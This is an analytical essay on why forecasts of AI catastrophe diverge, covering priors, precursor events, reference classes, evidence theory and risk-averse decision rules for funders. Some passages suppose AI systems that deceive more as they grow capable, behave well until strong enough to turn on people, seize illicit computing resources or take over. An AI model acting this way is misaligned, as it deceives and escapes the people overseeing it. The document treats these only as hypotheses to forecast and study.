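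The post illustrates this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the prominent AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. The post does not claim that either of them reasons with programs. Bostrom's analysis considers chances of catastrophe from 1% to 99%, so it doesn't depend on a single forecast.

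According to the post, averaging over many theories, including moderate ones, does not necessarily make the estimate steadier, because a change of language can favor or penalize whole families of theories together. Suppose the high-risk family gives doom a 50% chance and the low-risk family gives it 0.1%. If one language favors the high-risk family by 32 to 1 and another favors the low-risk family by the same margin, the average is 48% in the first language and 1.6% in the second. With a margin of 1,024 to 1, the averages are about 50% and 0.15%.

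Two such reasoners can differ only by a limited amount. A program in one language can be turned into a program in another by adding a translator, so switching languages lengthens a theory by at most the length of the translator. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the general result that the probabilities from any two universal languages agree up to a constant factor. If the translator takes k bits in each direction, the reasoners' odds between any two theories differ by a factor of at most 2^(2k).

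The post uses this limit to show that P(doom) cannot be just anything, but the limit is far too loose to help in practice. Four bits in each direction cover the gap between Maya and Leo, while a translator only 100 characters long takes about 800 bits, which would allow a factor with 482 digits. An upper limit also doesn't show that real frameworks are far apart. The post claims they are by assuming that people's frameworks reverse which futures look simple, but nobody has measured whether they do.

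Existential catastrophe is often defined as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody can confirm that a loss is permanent by watching for a finite time, because a recovery could always come later, so any rule that must give a verdict by some date will misjudge some futures. For a similar reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) separates the chance of a defined catastrophe from the chance that humanity recovers from it. It also notes that people could lose control of their future gradually, without any such catastrophe. Forecasters can avoid much of this trouble by asking about an observable event with a deadline, such as the death of nine tenths of humanity by 2100, but this leaves out some bad futures.

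### Which theories predict something different

A reader of the LessWrong post objected in a comment that there is plenty of everyday evidence about algorithms, economics and politics, that people on both sides constantly appeal to it, and that an ideal reasoner could surely use it to settle the matter. The reply was that even a lot of evidence doesn't help unless the rival theories disagree about it, and that once both theories have been built to match the whole record, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1.

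That is true of theories built to match the record, but the ways they match it count against them. A theory that originally predicted something else needs exceptions to fit what happened. The exceptions make it longer, so it loses prior weight under the post's own rule. A theory vague enough to fit any record spread its probability over many outcomes, so it gave little to the one that occurred.

The post also says that a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors, but this holds only for theories that predict no trouble until some condition is met, and trouble afterward. Under a theory with a constant yearly risk of 1.2%, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 1 in 200,000, so such a record would all but refute that theory.

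The argument's strength therefore depends on the theory of danger. If AI systems become more inclined to deceive as they become more capable, tests should find more deception in each generation of models, and experimenters can look for that now. Measuring the pace of AI research can likewise test the *AI 2027* team's prediction in Asterisk that research will accelerate sharply. If the main danger is people using AI to build weapons, attempts and near misses should appear before a global disaster does.

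Other theories are much harder to test. Suppose an AI system would behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win, then turn on people. Until then it would behave just as a safe system would, so any test of behavior would have a likelihood ratio of 1. Tests that look inside the system for hidden goals might still tell the two apart, if researchers could agree on how to interpret the results. A slow loss of human control through ordinary institutional change is also hard to test for, because each step might look like normal progress.

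Even a theory that predicts a clear precursor may not close much of the gap. The post's proposed remedy is again an agreement in advance, this time about an event that must come before doom, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. If both sides accept that there can be no catastrophe without this event,

chance of catastrophe = chance of the precursor × chance of catastrophe once it has happened.

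Suppose Maya gives the precursor a 40% chance and a catastrophe after it a 50% chance, which makes her forecast 20%. Leo gives them 2% and 6%, which makes his 0.12%. If the precursor occurs, Maya's forecast rises to 50% and Leo's to 6%, so the ratio between them falls from 167 to about 8. But Leo could also have reached 0.12% by giving the precursor the same 40% chance as Maya and a catastrophe after it only 0.3%. His forecast would then rise to 0.3%, and Maya's would still be 167 times as high. The precursor's occurrence resolves only their disagreement about how likely it was. A laboratory test would usually resolve less, because it can show that a system is able to do something in a test but not that any system will do it outside.

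Statisticians have used precursors in this way for other events that have never happened. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) estimates the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election. The simplest formula, applied to about 50 elections without a tie, gives a tie a 1 in 52 chance. In a later post on the paper, Gelman (2005) preferred to use data to estimate the chance that a state finishes within 10,000 votes of a tie, and then a model to estimate the chance of an exact tie from there. He suggested treating near misses in environmental hazards the same way.

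Estimating the chance of extinction from past events means extrapolating much further beyond the data than for elections, where people also understand how votes add up. titotal takes a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve, and extends the curve to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. titotal advises against taking the estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the estimate at least a thousand times smaller. Data on AI accidents would have the same weakness, and would describe present systems rather than the future ones people fear.

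Experts believe that some precursors would change their minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three people with excellent forecasting records, and identified 75 questions whose answers the participants expected would significantly change their views of AI risk. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all evidence short of catastrophe has a likelihood ratio near 1. But the participants may not change their views as they expect when the answers arrive. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also warns that short-term forecasts help only if the events they track really are precursors.

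### Belief and Plausibility

If a single number leaves out so much, people could report more than one. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes two further measures from evidence theory, an established branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides is known to have a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, since only two are known to be blank, so the Plausibility is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star.

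For AI, Lohn suggests asking experts to divide their opinion into three parts that sum to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and probability is C / (C + N).

| Case | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star on the die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
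| Expert with great ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| Possible skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| Possible concerned person | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

Both experts in the table would give a P(doom) of 25%. The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks catastrophe fairly unlikely. The second has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule catastrophe out. More research could change the second expert's mind a great deal and the first expert's hardly at all, so a funder would want to know which of them gave the estimate.

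The last two rows represent the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, whose forecasts stood at 0.1% and 25% when the study began. They show that it is mathematically possible for people whose forecasts differ by a factor of 250 to have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. However, Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs really do differ.

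Most of the difficulty remains, because the 1/3 for the die assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who expects the hidden sides to be blank would say 1/6, and someone who expects half of them to have stars would say 5/12. Each of these assumptions is a prior, and the second expert has to rely on one for 99.6% of the question.

Combining experts' opinions requires more judgment. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their combined Plausibility is 1. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that the new measures, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

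Probability theory can also express the difference between the two experts. A beta prior equivalent to one event in four trials and another equivalent to 250 events in 1,000 both give 25%, but one more event would raise the first to 40% and leave the second at about 25%. Lohn objects that such curves impose a shape that the evidence rarely justifies. Still, stating a prior's strength as well as its average conveys much of what the three-part answer would add. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that work on catastrophic AI risk usually does neither and leaves uncertainty implicit in narratives and scenarios.

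The practical part of Lohn's proposal takes little effort. Anyone who asks an expert for the probability of a catastrophe should also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. If Maya answered that there is little evidence either way, and Leo that there is strong evidence against a catastrophe, they would know to begin with Leo's evidence.

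## Choosing what to compare advanced AI with

Leo would probably point out that people have feared many new technologies and none has ended the world. Maya could answer that large mammals died out after humans arrived. Both would be citing real events, and either comparison could apply, because advanced AI is a new technology and might also be a more intelligent rival. They would therefore start from different estimates of the risk.

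The reference class problem is that a single event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies alone do not show which class to use. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo where most of the crowd got in without paying. One spectator, Alfred, is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians, so the chance that Alfred paid is 90% or 67%, depending on the class used. Narrowing the class to Canadian former Boy Scouts does not help, because Alfred is the only one there.

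In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every leading account of probability has its own version of the reference class problem. That includes accounts that treat a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency, as people usually do with P(doom). For a degree of belief to reflect the historical record, Maya still has to decide which part of the record is relevant. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor who calls a patient's risk a degree of belief must still decide which objective facts should constrain it.

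### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff used several reference classes to estimate a prior for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff collected frequencies for each class, converted them where possible into a risk over 50 years, and averaged them, weighting each by how relevant it seemed.

| Class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
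|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that died out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risks from asteroids, bioterrorism, nuclear war and others | 0 to 0.056% | 0.0054% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Extinctions so far (none), combined with a prior | 0.61% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Serious incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.10% | 0.072% |
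| Consumer products | Recalls and other serious defects | Almost 0 to 59% | 2.3% |

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, less to the known threats, and much less to the others, and warned that the data on AI incidents were too sparse to extrapolate from confidently. The resulting prior ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

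Much of that spread arises within a single class. About half the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only example of a newly superintelligent species, the frequency of extinction is 50%. But other great apes are also intelligent by animal standards, and Freitas-Groff knew of no case in which one of them had wiped out another species. Dividing that 50% by all eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. All three figures use the same fossils. They differ by a factor of up to 450 because they reflect different judgments about which animals resemble superhuman AI, and more fossils would not settle which judgment is right.

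The class of threatening inventions has a similar weakness. None of them has caused extinction, so Freitas-Groff used a beta prior with a and b both set to one half. After n harmless inventions, this gives an estimate of

1 / (2 + 2n).

The estimated risk of extinction is 5% if we count broad categories of invention (about nine, judging from the figures) and 0.6% if we count about 81 separate inventions. The record is also too short to rule out much higher risks. If each category had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have survived all nine about 1% of the time.

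The method of averaging also affects the result. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff reports an ordinary weighted average of 3.8% and a geometric mean of 0.03%. The highest estimates dominate an ordinary average, while a geometric mean gives very low ones much more influence. With equal weight on the 6.7% average for species and the 0.0054% average for known threats, the ordinary average is 3.3%, while the geometric mean, found by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, is 0.2%.

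If the weights are the chances that each class is the right one, the rules of probability require the ordinary average. The advantage of the geometric mean is that when people agree on a result's likelihood ratio, the result multiplies the combined odds by exactly that ratio, whether they average before or after seeing it.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can always answer one class with another. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection has some force but replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Leo could get 0.12% by giving the species average a weight of just under 2% and known threats the rest. Maya could get 20% by giving 40% of the weight to the undivided human record and the rest to known threats. (Their forecasts run to 2100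 and include the collapse of civilization, so the match is only rough.)

The estimate also depends on which outcome is considered. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that superhuman AI would control, and got 5% to 60%, far more than the chance of extinction. This share depends heavily on how resources are measured. Humans use about half of the world's land, but they and their domesticated animals make up only 4% of animal biomass. AI control of resources would not necessarily be a catastrophe, since people might still direct the AI.

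### Slow change or a rival species

Forecasters start from similar comparisons. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), skeptics tend to see change as gradual, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at about 90%, so they disagree mainly about what would follow.

The skeptics also saw a 30% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI within 1,000 years. If that risk were the same every year, it would come to about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the 0.12% they forecast. Unless the longer forecast covered much milder outcomes, the skeptics must expect most of the danger to come later, which would fit a belief in slow change.

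But the claim that "the world usually changes slowly" also depends on the choice of reference class. Very few years transformed the world, while a larger share of inventions did, and the size of that share depends on which inventions are included. Freitas-Groff estimated that about 18% of inventions with the potential to transform the world do so within 50 years, compared with 1.3% of historic inventions in general.

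The species comparison comes largely from Bostrom, who observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humans have this power because of their brains, so a machine with greater general intelligence might gain similar power over humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, calls this kind of argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. People also have a chance to design AI, which mammoths never had with humans.

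Another objection is that humans killed animals through hunting and disease, which may have no counterpart in AI. Freitas-Groff replies that these are examples of a general pattern of a species expanding into an environment without regard for its neighbors. That may be the right description, but it assumes that the general pattern matters more than the particular causes, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

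Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens disagrees with them and quotes a passage in which they object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species". Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as one example of how institutions slow the spread of a technology. They point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that it still depends on mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernize it.

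*AI 2027* bases its forecast on a causal story about AI automating AI research, so the forecast does not depend on a count of extinct animal species. But the story ends with AI that acts on its own and surpasses people at nearly everything, which is the kind of AI the species comparison describes.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle position between the two views. They see the views as different accounts of cause and effect, so a mixture might contradict itself. They also say that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A funder who is unsure which view is true can still give each a probability without combining them into a third theory.

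The two camps agree more about the comparison than their forecasts suggest. Both accept that strong AGI within a decade would not fit the normal-technology view. In their joint essay for Asterisk, they say that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Both also expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet. Part of their disagreement over reference classes is therefore a factual dispute about when strong AGI will arrive. In November 2025 the three signatories from *AI 2027* gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

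This agreement applies only if strong AGI arrives quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would take repeated feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. They also think their approach could remain useful if strong AGI came gradually. *AI 2027* suggests that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI exists.

Both camps support independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and a ban on giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and needs investment, but they differ on how much depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. A funder could therefore support audits without choosing a comparison, but would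 need some view of it to decide how much to spend on alignment.

### The case against risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no class of past cases, including electricity, is suitable for estimating the odds of extinction from AI. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, places forecasts on a spectrum according to how closely past cases resemble the event being predicted. Coin tosses are at the end where the resemblance is closest. For car accidents, using a different set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to match with past cases. Philip Tetlock, a leading researcher on forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and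 Kapoor put extinction from AI much further along the spectrum. They think we cannot learn from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A reliable theory can make up for the lack of a reference class, as it does with asteroids. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases, so scientists can estimate how often large ones occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable model for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict the computing power that AGI needs from the number of computations in a human brain, but this depends on much less certain assumptions and does not address loss of control. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and Narayanan and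 Kapoor describe the resulting probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They add that a forecaster's good record on other questions does not show skill at this one.

They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a probability without a sound method behind it cannot provide one. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision makers, so their argument about legitimacy does not apply to a private foundation, but their doubts about the forecasts' reliability still do.

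Readers of AI as Normal Technology replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, that they would increase it. One reader asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Another imagined reliable but vague news that aliens will arrive in 20 years. No past cases or theory would give a probability of disaster, but the reader thought that would be a poor reason not to prepare. A third answered that restricting AI might itself have enormous downsides, so uncertainty does not automatically favor restrictions either.

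People who refuse to estimate the risk still have to choose what to do. As another reader pointed out, preparing for one future can make things worse in another, so any set of priorities reflects a judgment about what is likely. Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 1 unit and might prevent a loss of 1,000. On expected value, it is worth adopting if it has more than a 0.1% chance of preventing the larger loss. A government that rejects the restriction is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it has some other reason, such as a principle about freedom.

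Forecasts can also help people reason when nobody trusts the final number. One reader divided an AI takeover into five steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

- People develop AGI (95%).
- They build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy (65%).
- Alignment fails (20%).
- The misaligned AI is able to take over (50%).
- No well-behaved AI stops it (15%).

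Multiplying these gives 0.9%. Someone who finds the result too low can say which step they dispute. For example, changing the third step's probability from 20% to 80% raises the total to 3.7%. A critic objected that disaster could come in many ways and from many companies, so one unlikely route does not make the total risk small. The reader who proposed the steps wanted to lower the estimate further, partly because the argument resembled the thinking of doomsday cults, which introduced a reference class into an estimate built without one.

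Another comment pointed out that AI risk lacks the natural baseline that asteroid risk has, which is the chance of an impact if nobody intervenes. AI has no equivalent because people build it, and making it controllable is part of making it useful. The commenter concluded that probabilities are useless here, but forecasters who differ only because they assume different amounts of safety work could remove that disagreement by each giving the chance of catastrophe for the same stated amount.

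### How far evidence can decide

Evidence is most useful when there are many predictions to check. Roth and Tolbert show that two statistical models cannot both fit all the evidence and still differ greatly on a large number of cases. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether patients will be readmitted. For the same 1,000 patients, one model gives each a 40% chance and the other gives each 20%. Those patients form a reference class. If 210 of them are readmitted, the 40% model is wrong about this class and the hospital can correct it. If 300 are readmitted, both models are wrong. A single patient's outcome, though, would be compatible with both models.

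Extinction from AI resembles the single patient. The rival worldviews also imply many smaller predictions, and checking the ones on which they differ could expose errors. But a worldview could lead to very accurate predictions about the spread of AI through the economy and still be wrong about extinction.

Knowing how a threat causes harm can discredit a reference class even when there are no outcomes to count. It is hard to kill every human by accident, but a superhuman AI, unlike an asteroid, might pursue goals and look for survivors. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the frequencies for known extinction threats to understate the risk from AI. Someone who accepts this should give that class less weight, but the argument does not establish whether to move the weight to species, inventions or something else, or how much higher the estimate for AI should be.

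A failed prediction can have a similarly limited effect. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, a forecast of AI and its effects on society. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI as Normal Technology* that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate" but that its predictions about social effects were wrong overall, as Kokotajlo conceded. This failure is evidence against predicting social change directly from technical progress. It does not show that social change will be slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that the prevalence of AI companions surprised most observers. The failure also has little bearing on the species comparison, which concerns AI far more capable than anything that existed in those years.

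If strong AGI arrived within a decade, both camps would stop comparing AI to electricity. They would still have to decide whether humans' position relative to AGI was more like that of the megafauna that met the first humans or that of the mice that live alongside chimpanzees.

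## Attitudes to risk and to unknown odds

Two funders could agree on what to compare AI with, on every probability and on the worth of every outcome, and still choose differently. Suppose program A is certain to do 1 unit of good, while program B has a 1% chance of doing 200 units and otherwise does nothing. A funder who maximizes expected value would value B at 2 units and choose it. Karl, who squares probabilities before using them as weights, values B at 0.02 units and chooses A.

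Karl follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule. For a gamble with more than two outcomes, the rule ranks them from worst to best and climbs the ranking one step at a time:

value = worst outcome + r(chance of at least the next outcome) × (improvement over the worst) + r(chance of at least the one after that) × (further improvement) + …

The worst outcome counts in full because the person is sure to get at least that much. Each later term is an improvement on the outcome below it, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of someone choosing between a dull job worth 4 and a start-up that could turn out to be worth 1, 4, 6 or 7. The start-up has an 80% chance of being worth at least 4, a 30% chance of at least 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected value is

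1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

so it narrowly beats the job. With r(p) = p², the three weights fall to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, the start-up is worth only 3.10, and the job wins.

Squaring reduces the weight of an 80% chance by a fifth and the weight of a 1% chance by 99%, so this attitude matters most for rare events. Even slight caution can reverse the choice between A and B. With r(p) = p^k, A ranks above B once k is above about 1.15. Someone with k at that level would value a coin toss for 100 units at 45 instead of 50, and might seem almost neutral about risk in everyday life.

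As with the safety research, Karl needs stronger evidence than expected value requires. B's chance of success would have to exceed 7.1% rather than 0.5%.

### When the odds are unknown

People may also dislike ambiguity, or uncertainty about the odds themselves. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two urns. One holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever color wins, although no single probability of drawing red from the second urn could make it the worse bet for both colors.

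Suppose B's chance of success lies somewhere between 0.1% and 2%. Lohn's Belief and Plausibility could describe such a range, but a funder also needs a rule for acting on it. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler set out the conditions under which a person judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range of probabilities. B is worth 0.2 at the bottom of the range, so a funder following this rule would choose A. A funder who used the midpoint of 1.05% would value B at 2.1 and choose B.

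*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses a stricter test, which ranks one option above another only if it does at least as well on every probability in the range. This test ranks neither A nor B above the other, because B is worth anything from 0.2 to 4 and A is worth 1. People can also compare the options by putting some weight on the best case and the rest on the worst. B wins if the best case gets more than about 21% of the weight.

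Research can help settle this disagreement by narrowing the range. If studies raised the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.6%, even the worst case would favor B, by 1.2 to 1. If they lowered the top to 0.4%, everyone would choose A. But for AI catastrophe, much of the range comes from priors and the choice of reference class, which few experiments would change before a funder has to decide.

### The state of the world or one's own difference

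So far, both cautious rules have applied to the good that the funder's own program does. A funder could apply them to the state of the world instead. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would do 200 units of harm, and B is sure to prevent it. A still adds 1 unit whether or not the catastrophe happens.

| Rule | Value of B, judged by the funder's own difference | Value of B, judged by the state of the world |
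|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 1% chance | 2 | 2 |
| r(p) = p², 1% chance | 0.02 | 3.98 |
| Worst case, chance from 0.1% to 2% | 0.2 | 4 |

A is worth 1 in every case, so both cautious rules reject B in the middle column and choose it in the last one. A funder who fears achieving nothing sees a 99% chance that B will fail, while a funder who fears a bad outcome for the world sees a 1% chance of disaster that B would remove. The first funder's worst case is that the catastrophe was very unlikely anyway, and the second funder's is that it had a probability as high as 2%.

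Karl's earlier choice of the health program over AI safety research depended on judging by the lives the grant itself would save. If Karl had applied the same p² to total lives lost, the research would have been worth 360 lives against the health program's 100. Karl would then have valued the research more than Ruth, who put it at 200.

*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak, 2023) compares three programs with the same expected value. One insures against a disaster, one brings a small, steady benefit, and one is a lottery ticket for an enormous gain, such as settling other planets. Someone who is risk-averse about how the world turns out ranks the insurance first, the steady benefit second and the lottery ticket last. But if nobody knows how far a donation would reduce the chance of disaster, someone who dislikes ambiguity has a reason to prefer the steady benefit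 to the insurance, even when judging by how the world turns out. In AI safety, both the size of the danger and how far the work would reduce it are uncertain.

Risk aversion about the world also stops favoring safety work when disaster is the likely outcome, because safety work then raises only a small chance of a good outcome, and risk aversion gives such chances little weight. With r(p) = p², cutting the chance of a 200-unit catastrophe from 10% to 9% is worth 3.62 units, but cutting it from 90% to 89% is worth only 0.42.

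Greaves and colleagues argue that risk aversion about the difference one makes conflicts with benevolence, the wish that the world go better. In a version of one of their examples, a coin toss decides how well the world goes. If nobody acts, heads gives 10 and tails gives 0. One program adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 25. Each program gives an even chance of 10, but the other half of the time the second gives 25 instead of 20. Anyone who cares only about how well the world goes should therefore choose the second. If Karl judges by the difference made, he values the first at 10 and the second at only 6.25, so he would choose the first.

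The attitude can also defeat its purpose when several people share it. In another of their examples, two donors each choose between saving two lives at a small cost and a free gamble that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the gambles will succeed. If both donors gamble, they will certainly save four lives. If both choose the safe option to be sure of making a difference, they save the same number but each pays the cost. Two foundations that back opposite theories of AI risk could be in a similar position if exactly one theory is right.

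Greaves and colleagues say that such preferences are not purely benevolent, but they do not call them immoral. *Better difference-making views* also objects that this attitude tends to favor doing nothing, because almost any program could backfire. For example, a program with a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of 10 units of harm has an expected value of 2, but with r(p) = p² it is worth −2.8.

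Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports that different kinds of risk aversion shift the ranking of causes in opposite directions. It compares helping insects, which are very numerous but may not be sentient, with helping chickens and people. One kind of risk aversion strengthened the case for insects, while two others weakened it. Like AI safety, insect welfare combines a low chance of mattering with a very large possible effect. According to *How Rethink Priorities is Addressing Risk and Uncertainty*, the organization finds no decisive argument for a single decision theory and looks for options that do well under several. If only the next few generations are counted, one such option is campaigning for companies to treat chickens better.

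### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

A very long and miserable future could be worse than extinction, so caring about the state of the world does not always favor preventing it. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew argues that risk aversion can lead a longtermist, someone who gives priority to the far future, to oppose preventing extinction.

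Pettigrew's model has four possible futures, valued in years of extremely happy human life:

| Future | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| A middling future | Almost 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10^4 |
| A billion years of misery | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

A donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other three futures become more likely in proportion to their existing chances. The next table breaks down the resulting change in value, in millions of happy life-years.

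| Source of the change | Expected value | r(p) = p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long, happy future | +1,010 | +4.8 |
| Middling future | +1 | +1.5 |
| Long, miserable future | −10 | −15 |
| Total | +1,001 | −9 |

In expected value, the happy future outweighs the miserable one because it is 100 times as likely. The risk function shrinks the happy future's contribution by a factor of about 200, because it is an improvement with only a tiny chance of happening, and makes the miserable future count 1.5 times as much. The donation then does harm overall, and spending money to bring about a painless extinction would be better than not spending it. This requires only moderate risk aversion, at a level where someone would trade a 50% chance of 100 units for a sure gain of just over 35.

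Pettigrew finds that the preference for extinction holds whatever the starting probability of extinction, but at this level of risk aversion it disappears if art, science and similar goods make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable. It can also disappear if donations improve the future as well as making it longer. Pettigrew is unsure what to conclude and does not want readers to redirect their giving.

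A second argument extends the conclusion to people who are not risk-averse themselves. Suppose the leader of a group of eight roped climbers must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent, and cannot consult the others. Three of the eight would want to descend. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so everyone might have to choose cautiously on their behalf.

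Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, replies that respecting people's attitudes to risk means judging how good a gamble is for each person by that person's own attitude, then combining the results. This is impossible for people who will exist only if the gamble turns out a certain way. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, add that present choices affect which attitudes future people will have. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent is a more natural reason for the leader to turn back.

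Their other objection applies even to donors who are risk-averse themselves. Replacing a miserable future with a happy or middling one is better than replacing it with extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. Attempts to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely, for instance if advanced AI took power from humanity without destroying it.

This is a good reason not to hasten extinction, but people who want the future to go well can still disagree about what to prioritize. A risk-averse longtermist may prefer work against permanent totalitarianism to work that only helps humanity survive. A longtermist who maximizes expected value could accept the same probabilities and values and still put survival first.

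### Whether risk aversion is a mistake

According to the orthodox theory of rational choice, Karl is making an error. One common argument is that people are cautious because each extra good appeals to them less, as a third doughnut does. *donating to high risk high reward charities* replies that a donation is not mainly about the donor and often helps many different people. But this doesn't answer Karl, who already values every unit of good equally. His caution is about how much an unlikely improvement should count.

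Buchak defends attitudes like Karl's with a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice produces the second, so nobody who maximizes expected utility can have both preferences. Buchak argues that people who have both can still pursue consistent goals in a consistent way, and rejects the charge that her rule exposes them to sure losses.

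Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that Karl's rule can give people a reason to avoid free information, which is awkward for anyone deciding whether to run experiments. If $5 million is worth twice as much to Karl as $1 million, the first gamble is worth 0.99 and the sure million is worth 1, so he takes the sure million.

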